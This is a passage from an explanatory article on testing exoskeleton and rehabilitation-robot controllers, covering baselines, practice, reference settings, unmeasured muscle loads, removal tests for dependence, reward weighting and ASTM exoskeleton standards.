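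2. Measure the person without the robot before she first uses it.
3. Let her practise, and check that her response has levelled off.
4. Retest one fixed setting throughout.
5. Measure joints and muscles that the reward leaves out.
6. Switch the assistance off, then test her at once and again after a delay.
7. Repeat the tests after several weeks of use.

### Purpose and baseline

Designers should write down the robot's purpose before they collect any data, because the same fall in muscle activity can be a success for a hiker and a failure for a stroke patient. A useful statement includes the outcome, the loads that must not rise, and whether the person will eventually have to manage without it. For example, "After six weeks she can put a cup on a shelf without the robot, and her neck works no harder than before" covers all three, while "lower muscle activity" gives only a vague outcome. If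 the engineer and the therapist can't agree on a statement, they may want different things from the robot, or the robot may have two uses that need separate rewards.

The unassisted baseline has to be measured before the person uses the robot, because the robot may still influence what they do afterwards. Lee and Mombaur recorded four minutes of sitting and six minutes of walking before anyone put on the exoskeleton. These measurements take less than half an hour, including setup, but require a breath analyser.

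If the baseline shifts between the start and end of a session, fatigue or growing familiarity with the treadmill may be affecting the results. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* guarded against these effects by repeating the unassisted trials after the assisted ones.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* reports on the same eight people in the same session, and the two papers share one set of baseline readings. An unusually high baseline would inflate the savings in both papers, so the two results are not independent evidence.

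To detect dependence, a therapy trial also needs similar patients who practise without the robot. One option is to give half the patients the robot immediately and the other half six weeks later. Everyone then gets to use it, but the trial needs about twice as many people.

### How much practice is enough?

Experimenters have given people very different amounts of practice. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), 11 novices walked for about five minutes as the torque rose gradually from zero, then began choosing their own settings. *Biomechanical effects of soft and rigid passive back occupational exoskeletons* (2025) cites evidence that trunk movement and perceived pressure take three or four one-hour sessions to settle with a soft back exoskeleton. *Adaptation to a Whole-Body Powered Exoskeleton* (2026) counts people as experienced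 only after more than three months, and notes that its novices may not have reached their best in three short sessions.

A reviewer should therefore look beyond the number of minutes for evidence that the response has levelled off. A plateau within one session is weak evidence. In Lee and Mombaur's study, one walker's knee movement met the 2-degree test within a minute, then strayed outside the limit between about minutes 4 and 22. Another's met the test after 14 minutes but failed it again from minute 21 to the end. *An outdoor dual-task study on cognitive-motor interference during exoskeleton-assisted walking* (2025) found no significant change between the second and third trials of a 20-minute session, but its researchers say that only a longer study could show whether people had finished adapting.

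A better test is whether each person's readings are similar on two separate days, for every measurement that matters. If the readings are still changing, the person needs more practice. If they have stopped changing, the person may still have settled on a poor way of using the device, or tiredness may be cancelling out learning. The experimenter can check for a poor gait by asking the person to try different step rates for 15 minutes, as Selinger and colleagues did with a metronome. If the person's energy use then falls and stays lower, the earlier gait wasn't the best available.

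Practice is the most time-consuming part of the procedure. At Stanford, Poggensee and Collins needed about 29 hours of laboratory time per person for 9.2 hours of walking, because of setup and breaks. They tested healthy, active people and consider the protocol impractical for patients.

### Retesting a fixed setting

Suppose a walker uses 3.2 W/kg with a standard setting on Monday and 2.5 W/kg with a tuned setting on Friday. Tuning appears to have saved 0.7 W/kg. But if she tries the standard setting again on Friday and uses 2.7 W/kg, then 0.5 W/kg of the improvement came from practice and only 0.2 W/kg from tuning.

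Poggensee and Collins started every 18-minute round of their search with the same generic pattern. This took two minutes each time, or eight minutes of a 72-minute training session, and needed no extra equipment. It is probably the most useful step in the procedure for the time it takes. Without a reference setting, an experimenter can easily mistake the effects of practice for those of tuning. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization* (2026), people rated a walking robot more comfortable and natural in the last trial than in the first, but their ratings did not differ between personalised and standard gait patterns. An experimenter who had always tried the personalised pattern last would have credited it with the improvement.

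The subtraction assumes that practice helps equally with both settings. A person who has walked with the reference setting many times may be unusually good at it, which would make tuning look less useful than it is. If results with the reference setting get worse during a session, the likely causes are tiredness, a loose strap or a harmful habit. Letting the person rest and refitting the device should remove the first two.

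In the Stanford protocol, the researchers sorted each round's seven randomly drawn patterns by peak torque so that the wearer wouldn't feel sudden jumps. If the torque increased through the round, a novice always met the strongest patterns after the most practice, which would make those patterns look better, while tiredness would make them look worse. A reference reading at the start of each round can't reveal either effect. Repeating it at the end would help, but would take two more minutes.

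Poggensee and Collins used a double-reversal order, ABCDDCBA, for the final comparisons. Condition A comes first and eighth, B second and seventh, and so on. Each condition therefore has an average position of 4.5, and a steady drift affects all four equally. But learning is usually fastest at the start, so A would still look worse than D if people hadn't finished adapting.

They also expressed savings as a percentage of energy use at zero torque on the same day, which reduces the effect of day-to-day variation. A reviewer should ask for the original readings as well, because that percentage can grow when the person gets worse at walking without help. If assisted walking uses 2.7 W/kg and walking at zero torque uses 3.0, the saving is 10%. If the zero-torque figure later rises to 3.5 and the assisted figure stays at 2.7, the saving is 23%, although the assistance is no better than before.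 At Stanford, the fitted energy use during assisted walking fell, so a worsening baseline can't explain the whole gain.

### Measuring what the reward leaves out

If the reward covers the calf, the experimenter should measure the thigh, and if it covers the shoulder, she should measure the neck and back. She can use earlier studies to choose which muscles to measure. According to *Adverse Effects Due to the Use of Upper Limbs Exoskeletons* (2025), arm-support devices mainly increase activity in the back of the shoulder and the latissimus dorsi, a large back muscle, and reduce it in the front of the shoulder, the biceps and several other muscles.

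Thorough measurement requires a well-equipped laboratory. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users* used electrodes, 55 reflective markers and a treadmill that measures force, but its analysis still excluded the trunk, the arms and sideways movement of the legs. Lee and Mombaur tracked joints with eight ordinary digital cameras and commercial software, which takes less preparation but doesn't measure muscle effort.

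A reward fails the test for compensation if load rises and stays high somewhere the reward doesn't measure. Small differences in electrode placement between days can produce a false rise, so researchers should compare each reading with one from ordinary walking on the same day. Beginners also tense muscles that they later relax, so a rise that fades with practice is less worrying.

Averages over a whole task can hide a brief increase in muscle activity. If a steadily working muscle doubles its activity for a tenth of each stride, its average rises by only 10%. The large hamstring increases at Stanford occurred while the leg was swinging, so an average over the stride would have understated them.

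### Switching the assistance off

A removal test takes away the robot's help and keeps the task the same. For therapy, the person should take the device off if possible, since an unpowered exoskeleton still adds weight. A test done immediately after removal should record the first few movements separately, because an after-effect can disappear within a minute. People doing walking tests need a safety harness or rail in case they stumble on the first unaided step.

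The delayed test should come after rest and ordinary movement, preferably on another day. Together, the two results narrow down the possible causes:

| Immediately after removal | After a delay | Likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than baseline | Same as baseline | After-effect | Tiredness at the end of the session |
| Worse | Worse | Possible dependence | Illness, or less practice without the robot |
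| Better | Same | Skill that didn't last | A warm-up effect |
| Better | Better | Lasting improvement | Recovery that would have happened anyway |

Only the comparison group can rule out dependence in a patient who has improved. The immediate test takes minutes, but the delayed test requires another visit, and some people won't come back.

Researchers often don't measure after-effects. Poggensee and Collins didn't because they were studying assistance rather than rehabilitation, so their unusually long experiment provides little evidence about dependence. *Adaptation to a Whole-Body Powered Exoskeleton* calls for tests of what people retain after training.

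Changes in strength and habits may take weeks to appear, so the experimenter should repeat the baseline, reference and removal tests after that time. She should also record how much each person used the device. A worker may get weaker because the exoskeleton did too much, or because of illness or a move to an easier job. The main drawbacks are the time required and the loss of participants, as in the Ford trial.

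### How much should a removal test count?

A designer can put the result of a removal test into the reward itself. The error-and-forgetting model, in which a person and a robot share a task that needs an effort of 1, shows how much then depends on the weight. Let $e$ be the tracking error during practice, $e_{off}$ the first error after the robot switches off, and $w$ the weight on removal:

$$\text{cost} = e^2 + w\,e_{off}^2$$

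| Robot | $w=0$ | $w=0.1$ | $w=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
| Never reduces its help | **0** | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Gradually reduces its help | 0.033 | **0.054** | 0.095 |

With no weight on removal, the best choice is the robot that never reduces its help and leaves the person passive. At a weight of 0.1, that robot is the worst choice and the robot that reduces its help is the best. At 0.3, having no robot is best. The best choice changes at weights of about 0.04 and 0.20.

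A designer can choose the weight by estimating how often the person will move without the robot. If a share $p$ of her movements are unassisted, and each goes as badly as the first one after removal, then $w = p/(1-p)$. The robot that never reduces its help is best if $p$ is below 4%, and having no robot is best if $p$ is above 17%. A hiker with an augmentation device may need to walk unaided only when the battery runs out, so the designer can reasonably set the weight near zero, though not at exactly zero if a flat battery could leave her stranded on a mountain.

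For a patient who will go home without the robot, the best option under this calculation is always no robot, because the model omits any benefit from practice that she could manage only with help. A therapy designer should compare patients' actual results after training rather than use a large weight as a substitute for those results.

The timing of the removal test also affects which robot scores best. After five unaided movements, the person who became passive with a robot that never reduced its help has an error of 0.31, and the person whose robot reduced its help has an error of 0.27. With a weight of 0.1 on these errors, the total penalty is 0.010 for the robot that never reduces its help, 0.040 for the one that does and 0.069 for no robot. The robot that never reduces its help is best again, and stays best until the weight reaches about 1.4.

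The reversal occurs because the model includes after-effects but no lasting loss of strength or skill. An immediate test matters if the first unaided movement could cause a fall, but a delayed test matters more for therapy. A reward based on only one of these tests could favour the wrong robot.

A controller could also learn to exploit removal tests that come at predictable times. It could do nearly all the work, then withdraw its help for five movements before each test, which would cut the passive person's error from 1.00 to 0.31. Random timing would make this harder, and a separate evaluation whose results never reach the controller would be even safer.

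### Safeguards inside the reward

Measuring a neglected joint lets designers penalise extra load there. In the shoulder-and-neck example, the robot gains no reward by raising the housing once the reward penalises a point of neck strain as much as a point of shoulder strain. If the neck penalty is any smaller, raising the housing still increases the reward. The load may also shift again, to another joint that the reward doesn't penalise.

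A penalty can also be too strict. A steep penalty on percentage increases in muscle activity would have rejected the Stanford patterns that saved the most energy, because they increased hamstring activity, even if those muscles were still working lightly. A limit based on what the muscle can sustain would make more sense, but researchers would first have to find that limit.

Some designers instead limit how far the person may depart from normal gait. In the Stanford data, the foot pointed down 14 degrees further with the tuned patterns than with zero torque, so a 10-degree limit at the ankle would have ruled out the most economical gait. The hamstrings also worked much harder, but knee movement during the leg's swing didn't change significantly, so a limit on knee movement would have missed the extra effort. For someone recovering from a stroke, it also isn't obvious whose gait should count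 as normal.

Wolbrecht and Emken and colleagues used decaying assistance against slacking, a method that doesn't require anyone to define a normal gait. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) describes similar rules that adjust the robot's force, its stiffness or the timing of the movement. A robot could therefore reduce its force while a stiff guide continued to steer the arm, and the patient might still contribute little.

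Fading the robot's help also leaves a permanent error for someone whose weakness is permanent. Emken's robot ignored errors within three standard deviations. Under that rule, a patient whose step height has a standard deviation of 2.5 cm would get no correction for errors of up to 7.5 cm, and she might trip on some of those steps. For a hiker, fading help makes the device less useful.

Limiting how fast the settings change gives the person time to adapt and makes her responses easier to interpret, but it may only delay the robot's take-over. In the model, suppose the person can already do the task with an error of 0.25. If the robot that never reduces its help can change its contribution by at most 0.01 per movement, it still ends up supplying about 92% of the effort after 100 movements. Without the limit, it reaches that share in a little over 50. A strict limit could also stop the robot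 from responding quickly to a stumble, so emergency help needs to be exempt.

Stability isn't a sufficient test either, because the robot that leaves the person passive is also stable. Emken and colleagues derived a condition under which the person's and robot's adjustments settle down together. With their average values, the pair would become unstable only if the person made a correction about 3.7 times the size of the error in a single step.

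These safeguards are worth using where they fit the stated purpose, but they do not replace the removal test, because they all depend on assumptions about which changes in the person are harmful.

### What do evaluation standards require?

ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, issued or renewed several on exoskeletons in 2025. The standards' published summaries recommend parts of this procedure but don't include a required test for dependence.

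The broadest standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Establishing Exoskeleton Functional Ergonomic Parameters and Test Metrics* (2025). It covers evaluation over hours and days, days and weeks, and months and years. It also covers effects on parts of the body away from the device, such as an arm exoskeleton's effect on the spine. A reviewer could use it to argue for longer trials and more sensors, but ASTM describes it as "a recommended approach and a set of options", so a manufacturer would not have to run every test.

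ASTM's *Standard Guide for Quantitative Measures for Establishing Exoskeleton Functional Ergonomic Parameters* (2021, renewed 2025) recommends measuring the same person repeatedly, either under different conditions or over time. It treats comparison with and without the exoskeleton as critical. Repeating the unassisted trials after weeks of use could turn this comparison into a removal test, but the guide's summary doesn't specify this. Manufacturers also decide which measures apply to their products.

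A narrower standard could miss compensation even if a manufacturer followed it. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Assessing the Effect of Back Exoskeletons* (2025) measures how much a device changes the load on the lower back during lifting and bending. It is not intended to assess risk to other parts of the body, or changes in risk caused mainly by twisting or bending sideways. The test would therefore not cover the extra sideways bending that Kazemi and Srinivasan found in simulated assembly work.

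ASTM's *Standard Practice for Assessment Method for Exoskeletons in Tool Handling* (2025) calls for realistic work scenarios, ideally with professional users. This should make the results more relevant to real jobs, but it doesn't by itself reveal a slow loss of strength. ASTM's *Subcommittee F48.02 on Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists a 2020 standard on training exoskeleton users, which is being revised. *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* cites a review that found no standard familiarisation period across studies, which makes their results hard to compare.

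The review *Intention Prediction for Active Upper-Limb Exoskeletons in Industrial Applications* (2025) recommends comparing a powered exoskeleton with no device and with the same device in passive mode. It then recommends a closely monitored week of familiarisation, followed by six to eight weeks of use. During those six to eight weeks, workers would mainly fill in short questionnaires about usability and how long they wore the device. Adding muscle measurements and an unassisted strength test at the end would make the trial far more informative about compensation and dependence.

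*Sensor-integrated industrial exoskeletons for ergonomic risk reduction* covers 106 studies, finds too little long-term validation in real workplaces, and calls for standardised field trials that follow workers over time. Its researchers couldn't retrieve 372 of the 539 reports they sought, so they may have missed some longer trials.

Clinicians don't have settled guidance on walking exoskeletons either. *Establishing consensus on the optimal applications of robotic exoskeleton walking* (Langan, Whyte and colleagues, 2026) describes their clinical use as highly inconsistent, partly for this reason. The study uses the Delphi method, which seeks expert agreement over repeated rounds of questions. It was still a preprint without peer review in spring 2026. Expert agreement on how to use these robots would not by itself show whether patients come to depend on them.
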